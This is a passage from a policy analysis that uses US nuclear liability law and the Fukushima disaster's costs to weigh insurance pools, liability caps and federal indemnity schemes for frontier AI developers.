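If a reactor owner does not pay its charge, the NRC can pay on its behalf and claim the money back. This gives the government a lien, a legal claim on all the owner's property. If the NRC decides that the owner can afford to repay but the owner fails to do so within 120 days, the NRC moves to suspend its licence for 30 days and can then terminate it. This is a serious threat to a solvent owner, since a reactor earns nothing without a licence, but much less of one to a bankrupt owner. If a bankrupt owner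 does not repay, the government bears the missing share, at least until it recovers something from the owner's property, and the other owners' charges do not rise to cover it.

### Closures and small reactors

The pool covered 102 reactors in 2018, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service briefing, and now covers 95. At today's maximum charge, seven more reactors would add $1.1 billion. The NRC can let an owner withdraw a reactor once it has permanently shut down and its fuel has been removed, and each withdrawal shrinks the pool by about 1 percent. The NRC's 2021 draft used a government forecast that implied about 79 reactors by 2050, which would raise $12.5 billion at today's maximum charge.

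The number of reactors also overstates how many independent companies would pay into the pool. In 2019, 12 parent companies owned 77 percent of the country's nuclear capacity. Exelon, the largest owner in the NRC's test, had the equivalent of 17.35 reactors, counting partial shares. At the current rate, an owner of that size would owe up to $2.7 billion after one accident, or about 18 percent of the pool. According to the draft, further mergers would increase the danger from one large owner getting into financial trouble.

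New reactors may not replace the lost contributions. The owner of a reactor of less than 100 electrical megawatts pays nothing into the pool, and the pool does not cover that reactor's accidents. The owner instead buys between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's power and how many people live nearby. NuScale, for example, has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. The Congressional Research Service points out that a single policy of up to $74 million would cover all six. The owner of one conventional reactor with the same output as all six, 462 megawatts, would need $500 million of primary insurance and owe up to $158 million toward other owners' accidents.

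Slightly larger reactors do join the pool, but the 2005 rule charges several small reactors at one site as a single reactor. It applies to reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each, with a combined output of no more than 1,300 megawatts. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge, instead of $995.6 million.

Lawmakers would face the same difficulty in deciding what to charge AI developers for. If the law charged for each model above a certain size, a developer could pay less by splitting the work among several smaller models or by merging two large models into one. Charging each company would avoid both problems, as long as the law treated a parent and its subsidiaries as one company.

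### Five payers instead of 95

If Congress made five frontier developers liable for up to $4 billion each after an AI accident, their pool would provide up to $20 billion. That is more than the nuclear industry's pool, but each developer's maximum charge would be about 25 times the maximum for a reactor. The pool would still cover only a fifth of a $100 billion loss, the size of the disaster in AIUC's main scenario.

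The developer that caused the accident might well be bankrupt by the time payments are due. Without its payment, the pool would shrink by 20 percent to $16 billion, enough to cover 16 percent of the $100 billion loss. Losing one reactor's payment shrinks the nuclear pool by only about 1 percent. To cover the whole loss, the four remaining developers would have to pay $25 billion each.

The money could also arrive too slowly. If Congress used the same ratio of annual to total limits as the nuclear scheme, each surviving developer would pay about $626 million a year. Together they would pay $2.5 billion in the first year, which would cover 2.5 percent of the victims' losses.

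These sums assume that the four survivors are as rich after the accident as before. But customers who had watched one company's AI agents shut down hospitals might stop using every company's agents, and regulators might order similar models offline. Suppose two of the survivors belong to large technology companies with plenty of other income and can still pay $4 billion each. The other two depend on AI sales and investors' money, and can pay only $1 billion each. The pool then falls to $10 billion, half of what Congress planned for, and the two weaker companies might fail as well.

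Nuclear owners face a milder version of this problem. A serious accident could lead regulators to shut other reactors, and Japan's utilities had to pay a levy after Fukushima while many of their reactors stood idle. But most reactor owners have other power plants or businesses, and people keep buying electricity after an accident. Some utilities can also recover costs through state-approved prices, though by 2018 about half of American nuclear sites were selling into competitive markets without that assurance. AI developers don't have captive customers either, and a business that loses confidence in AI can often go back to working without it.

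Congress could reduce this risk by requiring better security than a cash-flow statement. If each developer kept $4 billion of government bonds in escrow, the money would still be available if its sales collapsed. Rich companies could easily do this, but a startup would have to raise $4 billion that it could not spend on research, chips or safety. It would also lose the main advantage of a retrospective charge, which is that it costs little before an accident.

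Charging more companies would also help. A 2007 law set a small precedent by requiring American suppliers of nuclear equipment and services to fund the country's contribution to the international compensation fund. Congress could similarly charge the companies that supply AI developers with chips and data centers. Five suppliers paying $4 billion each would double the pool to $40 billion, or $36 billion if the responsible developer failed. But these suppliers sell to the same developers, so a collapse in demand for AI would hurt them as well. A much broader levy, such as one on every large business that uses AI, would spread the risk further, but most of those businesses have no influence over how developers train their models.

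### Dividing the bill

The nuclear scheme charges every large reactor the same amount, so the operator of a reactor of about 600 megawatts can owe as much as the operator of one of 1,400. Between 1975 and 1988 the NRC could reduce the charge for individual reactors based on their size, location and other hazards, but Congress removed that power. A company with many reactors still pays more than a company with one, so what a company owes rises to some extent with its size. An equal charge on each AI developer would take the same amount from a large company as from a small one.

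The table divides a $20 billion charge among five hypothetical developers that together earn $100 billion a year from AI. The large developer earns $50 billion and uses 35 percent of the group's computing power. The small developer earns $2 billion and uses 8 percent, but it has poor security, so an assessor attributes 30 percent of the group's risk to it and 25 percent to the large developer. The other three developers pay the rest.

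| Basis of the charge | Large developer's bill | Small developer's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $4 billion (8% of a year's revenue) | $4 billion (200%) |
| Revenue | $10 billion (20%) | $0.4 billion (20%) |
| Computing power | $7 billion (14%) | $1.6 billion (80%) |
| Estimated risk | $5 billion (10%) | $6 billion (300%) |

Charging every developer the same amount is simple and hard to manipulate, but it could bankrupt a small developer over another company's accident. Charging by revenue makes it much more likely that everyone can pay, but it also charges a careful, popular company far more than a careless one with few customers. A large technology company could also argue that most of its AI income comes from advertising or office software. A company that gives its models away might have hardly any revenue to charge.

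Computing power is a better, though still indirect, guide to which companies can build very capable models. A developer may use most of its chips to answer routine questions from millions of customers, and a rival may build a more dangerous model with fewer chips and a better method. The law would also have to decide whether to count only the computing power used for training.

Charging companies by estimated risk gives them the most direct reason to be careful, but the company least able to pay can get the largest bill. Risk is also the hardest basis to measure. The 2007 law on nuclear suppliers called for a risk-based formula, and the Department of Energy was still working on it in February 2025, although it was comparing suppliers in an industry with decades of operating experience. An AI regulator would have to compare models that had been on the market for a few months.

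The incentive may also be smaller than it looks. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that uses the whole pool, and the large developer cuts its share of the risk from 25 to 20 percent, its possible bill falls by $1 billion but its expected cost falls by only $10 million a year. That is 0.02 percent of its revenue, far too little to change how hard it races its rivals. A yearly premium or a regulator's threat to stop a release would probably influence it more.

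A reasonable compromise would base each developer's share on revenue, then raise or lower it by a limited amount depending on the developer's safety practices. The small developer in the table would start at $400 million, and poor security might double its bill to $800 million. Congress would need to set the shares before an accident, using the previous year's revenue. Otherwise the developers would spend the months after the accident arguing about them, and those whose sales had fallen most would try to pass their bills to the rest.

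### Friedman's shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, all the others should cover the rest. Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the customers of a bankrupt insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. A formula could estimate that risk from the developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses financial measures to set what each American bank pays for deposit insurance.

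Friedman wants the scheme to correct three problems: developers cannot pay for the worst harm they might cause, competition discourages each of them from spending on safety when its rivals don't, and regulators cannot keep up with the technology. He argues that if developers had to pay for each other's disasters, they would watch one another and share methods for detecting and restraining dangerous AI behavior. A developer that invented such a method would gain when its rivals copied it, because they would be less likely to cause a disaster that the developer had to help pay for.

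Friedman criticizes ordinary regulation because a rule based on a model's size could soon miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. His own formula, which uses computing power and model size, would go out of date in the same way. The bank comparison is also too favorable to the formula, since bank regulators can check their measures against many past failures.

The main safeguard against carelessness is what Friedman calls an exhaustion threshold. The other developers would owe nothing until the responsible one had paid all it could. If a company worth $30 billion caused $50 billion of harm, it would lose the whole $30 billion before its rivals paid the remaining $20 billion. Its owners would lose just as much without the scheme, so knowing that rivals would cover the rest gives them little reason to take more risk.

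This would deter the responsible company more than the nuclear scheme does. After a $10 billion reactor accident, primary insurance would pay $500 million, and owners would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner of the wrecked reactor would lose its plant, but it would pay victims the same amount per reactor as owners who had done nothing wrong.

Friedman accepts that some moral hazard might remain and offers two further replies. The first is that judgment-proof developers already take risks at their victims' expense, and his scheme would move that loss to the rest of the industry, which is better able than the victims to prevent it. The second is that developers would have more reason to put pressure on a rival if they believed the scheme had made it more reckless. The first reply is convincing, but the second works only if developers can find out what the rival is doing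 and have some means of stopping it.

Friedman worries that the exhaustion threshold could bankrupt a company that is best placed to limit further harm or is close to an important safety discovery. Its staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous buyer. He suggests other developers could instead start paying once damages exceed a fixed sum or a set percentage of the responsible company's capacity to pay, or when an official decides they should. To limit the extra moral hazard, the responsible company could have to repay them over time and lose access to government grants.

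Using up the bankrupt company's assets first would also be slow. Courts can take years to work out what a bankrupt company owns and who has a claim on it, and victims would have to wait. The nuclear charge can begin once losses appear likely to exceed the insurance. An AI law could have the other developers pay early and then recover what they can from the bankrupt company. The law would also have to count the assets of any parent company.

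A bigger difference from the nuclear law is that Friedman's article sets no maximum on what each surviving developer would owe. Suppose an accident costs $100 billion and the responsible developer pays $10 billion before it fails. If the other four split the remaining $90 billion equally, each owes $22.5 billion. If one of them cannot pay anything, the other three owe $30 billion each, and if a second cannot pay either, the last two owe $45 billion each. One company's accident could therefore bankrupt several others, including careful ones. A maximum charge would stop this chain of failures but leave the victims with less.

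Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable. A developer that expects to defeat most claims by disputing causation will not worry much about claims against a rival.

### Could rivals watch one another?

Any of the five developers could buy access to a competitor's model, test it for dangers such as helping with a cyberattack, and publish the results. But they cannot see from outside how well a rival protects its model weights, what its staff do with unreleased models, or whether its managers ignored a warning, and some of the worst accidents could start with failures in these areas.

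A worthwhile inspection program might not happen if a developer had to pay for it alone. Suppose one company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost each of its four rivals $4 billion. The expected cost to each rival is $40 million a year. An inspection program that halved the chance of an accident would save each rival an expected $20 million a year, or $80 million in total. If the program cost $50 million a year, the four rivals would gain by splitting the bill, but no single rival would fund it because the cost exceeds its own $20 million saving.

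Friedman expects developers to solve this by agreeing on safety practices, hiring outside auditors or forming mutual insurers. He cites the mutuals that many of the largest American law firms own jointly, even though the firms compete for clients and could buy ordinary insurance. Law firms also guard valuable secrets, so these mutuals show that competitors can sometimes trust a shared insurer. The comparison is limited, however, because one law firm's bad advice rarely costs tens of billions of dollars or scares away every other firm's clients.

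For AI, an outside auditor could inspect a developer's security and report only whether it met the agreed standard and how serious any failures were. Rivals would not need to see the underlying records, but they would have to trust the auditor, and a short report might omit details that would have alarmed their engineers.

Developers would also need some power over a company that failed the audit. They could raise its share of any future charge, or make passing the audit a condition of their mutual's cover. They could hardly order it to stop selling a model, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, who might use them to raise prices or delay better products. Friedman thinks American courts would probably allow genuine safety agreements, since they often weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

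That exemption would need limits. An agreement to test every new model for dangerous abilities is easy to defend, but an agreement to release no new models before June could protect either the public or a company whose model will not be ready until May. Congress could let developers agree on tests and security standards but leave release dates to a public agency. It should not exempt discussions of prices.

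Rivals may also gain customers if a careless developer collapses after an accident. A rival that gains $2 billion a year in extra profit would recover a $4 billion charge in two years, so it might not try very hard to prevent the accident. Developers have the strongest reason to watch one another when they expect an accident to drive customers away from all of them, but they would also be least able to pay the charge after such an accident.

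The burden would be greatest for new companies. Before selling its first model, a startup might have to prove it could pay $4 billion for accidents at much richer companies. If the existing developers also controlled the audits or the mutual, they could keep startups out by setting standards that only a company with thousands of engineers could meet. Charging by revenue would lower the financial barrier, and a public agency could hear appeals from companies the mutual had rejected.

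Exempting small companies altogether would be riskier. The nuclear exemption for small reactors makes some sense because a reactor's size roughly indicates how much harm it could do. But a small AI company with few customers could still release a very dangerous model. Such a company could pay a small share of the charge, but it would need the same safety inspection as larger companies.

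## The liability cap, federal indemnity and the promise from Congress

If a reactor accident caused losses above the liability cap, victims would have to rely on Congress's promise for the rest. Before 1982, the federal government would have paid part of the compensation below the cap.

### How the federal layer worked and shrank

Under the 1957 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission signed a contract with each licensee for the $500 million of federal indemnity. The current law, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the regulator sign these contracts before Congress appropriates money for them. Once the government expects to pay, it can take over the defense of a lawsuit and has final authority over settlements.

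The licensee paid $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of its reactor's thermal capacity. For a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts, the size in WASH-740, this was $15,000 a year for $500 million of cover. The government would have needed more than 33,000 years to collect the full sum from that reactor. The fee was therefore a bargain unless accidents large enough to use the full cover were extremely rare. It also did not vary with a plant's location or safety record.

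After 1975, each new large reactor added $5 million to the industry pool and took $5 million off the government's share, because the total stayed at $560 million. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978) describes a stage at which the owners of 63 reactors would have paid $315 million, private insurers $140 million and the government the remaining $105 million. Another 21 reactors, or fewer if insurers offered more cover, would have reduced the government's share to zero.

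That happened in 1982. The law still provides indemnity when a licensee's required financial protection is less than $560 million, but large reactors now have far more than that.

The federal backstop that CSIS recommends would give AI developers a layer of coverage that large reactors no longer have. Congress could make the federal share shrink over time, as it did for reactors. But the reactor share shrank mainly because utilities kept opening reactors, and the number of frontier developers may not grow in the same way. To shrink the federal share, an AI law would probably have to raise each developer's maximum charge or required insurance on a fixed schedule.

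### Where federal indemnity survives

The original federal indemnity still covers small reactors. If a six-reactor NuScale plant carried the maximum $74 million of insurance, the government would pay up to $486 million after an accident, or 87 percent of the $560 million cap. Congress has never indexed that cap to inflation, although it indexed the charge on large reactors and the limit for Energy Department contractors. *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* (Doane, 2021) suggested examining whether the insurance rules treat small and large plants unfairly, and said the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could correct any unfairness without a new law. The Congressional Research Service reports that the NRC has been studying higher coverage for small reactors.

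Universities and other nonprofit educational institutions do not have to buy insurance for their reactors. The government indemnifies them for liability above $250,000, up to $500 million per accident.

The government indemnifies the Energy Department's contractors for accidents abroad as well as at home. Congress raised the limit for foreign accidents from $500 million to $2 billion in 2024. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that the indemnity was cost-effective and had no adequate alternative. The department has an interest in attracting contractors, but there is a good reason to treat them differently from utilities, because they do the government's own work, some of it on nuclear weapons. The government is therefore paying for risks that it chose to create. The same argument could justify indemnity for an AI developer's dangerous military work, but not for its commercial products.

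### When losses may exceed the cap

If damages seem likely to exceed the cap, the NRC must survey the causes and extent of the damage and report quickly to Congress, the courts and the public. A reactor owner, insurer or other interested person can ask the federal district court to rule that claims may exceed the cap. After such a ruling, payments can't exceed 15 percent of the cap, about $2.4 billion today, without the court's approval.

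The NRC must then propose a plan that divides the money and reserves some for illnesses that appear later. Suppose the cap is $16.3 billion, known claims come to $20 billion and the court expects another $5 billion from future cancers. If the court treated everyone equally, each person would receive about 65 cents for each dollar of loss. The court could also give some claims priority, for example by paying medical bills before lost business income. It can stop people from collecting on judgments they have won. Otherwise the first people to win their cases could be paid in full, leaving nothing for someone who develops cancer ten years later.

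Within 90 days of the court's ruling, the President must send Congress an estimate of the losses above the cap and at least one plan for compensating victims in full. The President must also suggest where to find the money, which could include a tax on a particular industry. The cap protects reactor owners from further court judgments, but the law states that it does not prevent Congress from taxing them to pay for the disaster.

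The Senate has a fast procedure for these plans. If its committee has not acted after 20 days, supporters can move to bring the plan to the floor. Senators can debate it for at most ten hours and cannot amend it, and it fails if the Senate has not approved it within 60 days of continuous session. The House must also approve the plan, but the law sets no such procedure there, and the Senate can change its own rules at any time. No American nuclear accident has been costly enough to test these rules.

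### Why victims cannot enforce the pledge

Congress pledges to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public". This wording is stronger than the 1975 version, which referred only to protecting the public from the consequences of a disaster. The pledge still gives victims no enforceable right to money.

The pledge specifies no amount and leaves Congress to decide what is necessary. The Constitution allows the Treasury to spend only what Congress has appropriated, and one Congress cannot force a later one to appropriate anything. If Congress rejected the President's plan, a family with $500,000 of unpaid losses could not get a court to enforce the pledge. Under federal indemnity, however, the government signs a contract with the licensee, who can sue if the government breaks it.

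The pledge may still have political force. Congress has helped disaster victims without having promised to. The U.S. Supreme Court cites the relief it gave after a fertilizer cargo exploded at Texas City in 1947 and after Idaho's Teton Dam collapsed and caused a flood. But Congress did not pass the Texas City relief act until 1955. Both disasters also involved federal projects, since the fertilizer came from a government export program and the government had built the dam. These examples suggest that help would eventually come after a nuclear disaster, but they are weak evidence that it would be prompt. They are even weaker evidence of what Congress would do after an accident caused by a private AI company.

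### The Supreme Court upholds the cap

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor organization and 40 people who lived near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap. They sued the plants' builder, Duke Power, and federal regulators. They mainly argued that the cap violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from depriving people of property without due process of law.

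The trial court agreed with the plaintiffs. It held that the $560 million cap had no rational relation to the possible losses, that the Act encouraged carelessness, and that victims received nothing in exchange for the legal rights they lost.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1978, nine months before the accident at Three Mile Island. All nine justices voted to reverse, but three would have dismissed the case without deciding whether the cap was constitutional. One of them, Potter Stewart, thought it "sheer speculation" that a disaster on that scale would ever happen. The majority let the neighbors sue because the plants would heat local lakes and release small amounts of radiation, and because Duke probably could not have finished them without the Act. The industry's own claim that it needed the cap supported this second finding.

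Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. He admitted that any figure would be arbitrary in one sense, because nobody could know how much an accident would cost. Holifield, who had opposed the original bill, had told a hearing in 1974 that Congress "set an arbitrary figure because it seemed to be practical". Burger accepted the figure as a starting point because he considered a costlier accident very unlikely and Congress had committed itself to act if one happened.

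Burger also rejected the argument that the cap encourages carelessness, because Duke still had to satisfy the licensing authorities and a utility would probably suffer the largest losses from its own accident. The second reason is weaker for AI. A reactor accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, but a model that causes a disaster would usually still be intact afterward. The developer might lose customers, but it would not lose the model unless a regulator or court took it out of use.

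Burger pointed to the guaranteed fund, the waived defenses and Congress's pledge as what victims received in return for the cap. An expert had testified that Duke, one of the country's largest utilities, could pay only about $200 million before becoming insolvent. Adding the $140 million of private insurance would have given victims about $340 million to claim from, compared with $560 million under the Act. Burger concluded that the Act was a "reasonably just substitute" for the right to sue without a limit.

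The pledge thus helped to justify both the size of the cap and the loss of that right, even though victims cannot enforce the pledge. This is the least convincing part of the decision, because the pledge's value depended on politics at the time, whereas the guaranteed fund and the waivers were benefits that a victim could claim in court.

Victims might also be able to sue the government under the Tucker Act, which lets people seek the payment that the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes private property. A farmer whose land became unusable might argue that the government had taken it by allowing the plant and limiting the owner's liability. The Court said the Price-Anderson Act did not block such a lawsuit, but it did not decide whether one would succeed.

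A similar cap for AI would probably survive a challenge, because courts still give Congress wide freedom over economic regulation. However, some of Burger's reasons would not apply to AI. Nuclear companies had told Congress that they would leave the industry without a limit on liability, whereas frontier developers have built a large industry without one. Alphabet or Microsoft could also pay far more than $20 billion, so a cap at that level could leave their victims worse off than an ordinary lawsuit would. A bill that capped liability without guaranteeing a fund would be the hardest to defend as a fair exchange, although the Court left open whether the Constitution requires one.

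### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

Without the cap, a reactor owner that wanted full protection would have to buy much more insurance. The subsidy is the amount the owner saves by not buying it. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), compares it to free car insurance, which would be valuable even to a driver who never crashed. He is responding to supporters of nuclear power who have argued that, because no accident has ever reached the cap, there is no subsidy.

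Economists have produced very different estimates of the subsidy. The table gives them as published, without adjusting for inflation.

| Estimate | Liability cap at the time | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | About $7 billion | $22 million |
| The same estimate after Heyes and Liston-Heyes' correction | About $7 billion | About $2.2 million to $5.5 million |
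| Congressional Budget Office | About $10 billion | About $0.6 million |

In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated how likely losses of every size were. They fitted a curve to the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. An economist can use such a curve to calculate the average yearly loss above the cap, but the result depends heavily on the curve's shape, because the premiums concern losses far smaller than those above the cap.

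Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment on the earlier paper with the same main title, found that the earlier authors had misread the insurance contracts and so overestimated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Heyes later warned against trusting either result, because both assume that insurers know the true risk and have set the right premium. He thought insurers were as ignorant of the risk as economists, and he believed the true figure could well be ten times his own.

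Heyes also guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, which does not fit the other estimates. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even a subsidy of 0.5 cents per kilowatt-hour would come to $39 million a year, many times his own corrected figure.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* based its estimate on the likelihood of a fatal accident and the resulting damage, rather than on premiums. It took the likelihood from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia and the damage from an Energy Department model of a release at the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. Counting $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury, it arrived at an average cost of about $600,000 a year. The office concluded that even a figure ten times higher would add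 only 1 percent to the cost of electricity from a new plant.

The office's published numbers are inconsistent, however. It describes an accident that causes $500 billion of damage three times in every 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year. For the average to be $600,000 a year, the accident would have to happen about once every 830,000 years. The office warned against treating its estimate as precise.

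The estimates differ partly because the cap rose, but mainly because they rely on different sources. An insurer's premium includes a margin for what the insurer does not know. The budget office used engineers' calculations, which can miss causes of accidents that the engineers did not think of, and added no such margin. An insurer that had to keep $500 billion available for claims would also charge far more than the average loss. The budget office's figure therefore probably understates what owners save, even if the engineers were right about the risk.

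For today's 95 reactors, $0.6 million per reactor would total $57 million a year, and $22 million per reactor would total about $2.1 billion a year. Taxpayers do not necessarily bear this cost, because if Congress did nothing after a disaster, it would fall on the people with unpaid losses.

An estimate for an AI cap would be even less reliable. Insurers sell little cover for AI catastrophes, so there are few premiums to start from, and no engineering model can calculate how often a frontier model will cause a catastrophe.

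### Trout's indemnity program for AI

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government make this kind of protection explicit and charge AI developers for it in advance. Trout argues that no government can credibly refuse to help after a major disaster, so taxpayers already carry much of the risk for free. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. Trout measures size by effective compute, the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

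A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts would estimate the likelihood of each in a regular survey. If the agency put the damage from one kind of disaster at $200 billion and the experts put its chance at 1 in 1,000, the fee for that risk would be $200 million. A safeguard that halved the chance would cut the developer's fee by $100 million.

The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their own models but have an obvious reason to understate the danger. Trout's solution is a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The main part of the score for an answer is:

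score = log (share of people who gave the answer ÷ share that people predicted would give it)

Suppose 30 percent of the experts put the risk above 1 in 1,000, but the typical prediction was that 15 percent would. Each expert in that 30 percent scores the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The other 70 percent each score about −0.19, because their answer was less common than the predicted 85 percent. The government would pay the experts according to their scores.

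The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high expects that view to be more common than a skeptic would, and so expects skeptics to underestimate how common it is. Answering honestly therefore gives the expert the best chance of a high score, provided they believe most of the others are answering honestly too.

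A survey payment of a few thousand dollars would not persuade a developer to give up $100 million in fee savings. Trout suggests making the payments much larger, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The second approach could lead developers to exaggerate their competitors' risks in order to raise those competitors' fees, so a large majority of the survey's respondents would need to be independent experts. Trout would also fine developers for coordinating their answers and reward whistleblowers.

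### Would the fee reward safety?

Trout criticizes the nuclear indemnity fee because it could have influenced only one safety decision, the choice of a reactor's maximum power during design. An owner that trained its operators better or repaired a faulty valve still paid the same fee.

The AI fee could have a similar flaw. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, and offers a sample survey question about the danger of "an AI trained on compute x". If the survey contained only that question, the fee would not reflect each developer's safeguards, just as premiums based on company size would not. Trout also mentions individualized fees, which would avoid this, but the survey would then need separate questions about each developer, and most independent experts have never seen inside these companies.

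Trout prefers the survey to a system that relies heavily on inspections, because the survey should be cheaper and would let developers reveal how dangerous their work is without revealing secrets. But nuclear insurers learn about a plant by sending engineers to inspect it. An AI survey would probably produce better estimates if inspectors first gave the experts a confidential report on each developer.

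Even then, the scoring method cannot correct a mistake that most experts honestly share. It compares their answers with one another and never with what actually happens, so the fee will be wrong too. Heyes found the same weakness in the nuclear estimates, which assumed that insurers knew the risk. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula known as quadratic financing. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the government would add nothing. A company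 could cheat by splitting its contribution among several front organizations, and Trout accepts that the program would need defenses against this.

Because the program would spend its fees on research, it also would not build up a reserve for victims. After a $100 billion disaster, taxpayers would have to pay most or all of the compensation. The federal government could borrow that much, and victims would be far better off with an indemnity contract than with a pledge. The paper sets no limit on what the government would owe, so Congress would still have to decide how much to promise.

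For the worst risks, compensation would be impossible. Trout notes that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks, those of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The fee could then serve only as a tax that made developers take account of the danger, and it would be very hard to set. At the budget office's $5 million per death, the loss of all 340 million Americans would be valued at $1,700 trillion. If experts put the chance at one in a million, the fee for a single training run would be $1.7 billion, which a large technology company could pay. At one in 10,000, it would be $170 billion, which would stop almost anyone from training the model. The survey result would in effect determine whether the training run went ahead, though nobody could check the estimated probability against experience.

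## Fukushima as a test of the sums available

No American reactor accident has come close to the liability cap, so the best test of the American sums comes from Japan. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. More than 20,000 people had not returned home by September 2026, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

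### What the accident has cost

The latest official figures come from a November 2026 report by Japan's Board of Audit, which checks the government's accounts. Most of the numbers below are from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Dollar amounts assume 160 yen to the dollar, close to the April 2026 rate on japanir.jp's investor page *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026).

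| Cost | Paid so far | Latest estimate | Public liability in US law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation to people and businesses | ¥7.94 trillion ($50 billion) | ¥8.46 trillion ($53 billion) | Mostly |
| Decontamination outside the plant | ¥3.74 trillion ($23 billion), including storage | ¥3.76 trillion ($23 billion) | Probably, at least in part |
| Interim storage of contaminated soil | Included above | ¥1.55 trillion ($10 billion) | Probably, at least in part |
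| Decommissioning the plant | About ¥2.1 trillion ($13 billion) | At least ¥5.83 trillion ($36 billion) | No |

Japan's government plans for more than this, a total of ¥23.4 trillion ($146 billion). In December 2023, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry allowed ¥15.4 trillion for the first three rows, and the government assumes another ¥8 trillion for decommissioning. The total excludes some decontamination in the worst-affected areas, which the state pays for from its own budget.

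Early estimates were far too low. The ministry estimated the total cost at ¥11 trillion in 2013 and nearly doubled that estimate to ¥21.5 trillion in 2016, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022). The estimate for decommissioning alone rose from ¥2 trillion to ¥8 trillion, Obayashi and Hamada (2016) reported for Reuters. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima*, reports the Board of Audit's warning that decommissioning may cost considerably more than planned.

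American law treats these costs differently. Under the U.S. Code, public liability includes legal liability for injury, property damage and loss of use of property, as well as the reasonable costs that states and local governments incur in responding to an accident. It excludes damage to the plant. The owner of a wrecked American reactor would have to pay for decommissioning from its own money and its property insurance, and the required minimum of $1.06 billion in insurance would cover about 3 percent of Fukushima's $36 billion decommissioning cost. Landowners could claim for contaminated property and a state could claim for its cleanup work, but the Act is less clear about decontamination by the federal government.

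Some of the claims paid in Japan might also fail in an American court. TEPCO has paid about ¥447 billion to people who left areas where the government had not ordered an evacuation, and more than ¥90 billion for losses, such as those from foreign import bans, after it began releasing treated water into the sea. American victims would depend on state law for claims like these, and many states restrict claims for distress or lost income when the victim has no injury or property damage.

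The table compares three versions of the comparable cost with the American total of about $16.3 billion, including the surcharge.

| What the comparison includes | Cost | Shortfall | Share the US fund would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $53 billion | $37 billion | 31% |
| Compensation, decontamination and storage | $86 billion | $70 billion | 19% |
| The government's planning figure for the same three | $96 billion | $80 billion | 17% |

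The weak yen makes these gaps look smaller than they were for much of the period. At 110 yen to the dollar, a typical rate in the late 2010s, the middle figure would be $125 billion.

The American money would also arrive slowly. By the end of March 2012, a year after the accident, TEPCO already expected to owe ¥2.55 trillion, or about $16 billion, according to its Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan, which the Japanese government approved in January 2026. Claims of that size would use up almost the whole American fund, but after one year the American system would have supplied at most $500 million from insurance and about $2.3 billion from the first annual charge on reactor owners. If the law set no overall limit, the owners would need about 36 years at that rate to raise the rest of the $86 billion. An advance from Congress could speed up payment.

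### How Japan found the money

Japanese law makes the operator liable without proof of fault and sets no limit on the operator's liability. In 2011 it required TEPCO to have only ¥120 billion (about $750 million) of cover for the site. That was somewhat more than an American site's primary insurance, but less than 1 percent of the current estimate of ¥13.76 trillion. Because an earthquake caused the accident, the cover came from a government indemnity contract instead of private insurers. Japan had no industry pool to supplement it.

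The government created one after the accident. It set up a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, which TEPCO first asked for money in October 2011, less than eight months after the meltdowns. The arrangement works in four steps:

1. The state gives the corporation special bonds, now up to ¥15.4 trillion, which the corporation can exchange for cash when it needs to.
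2. The state raises that cash through one-year loans from banks and other lenders.
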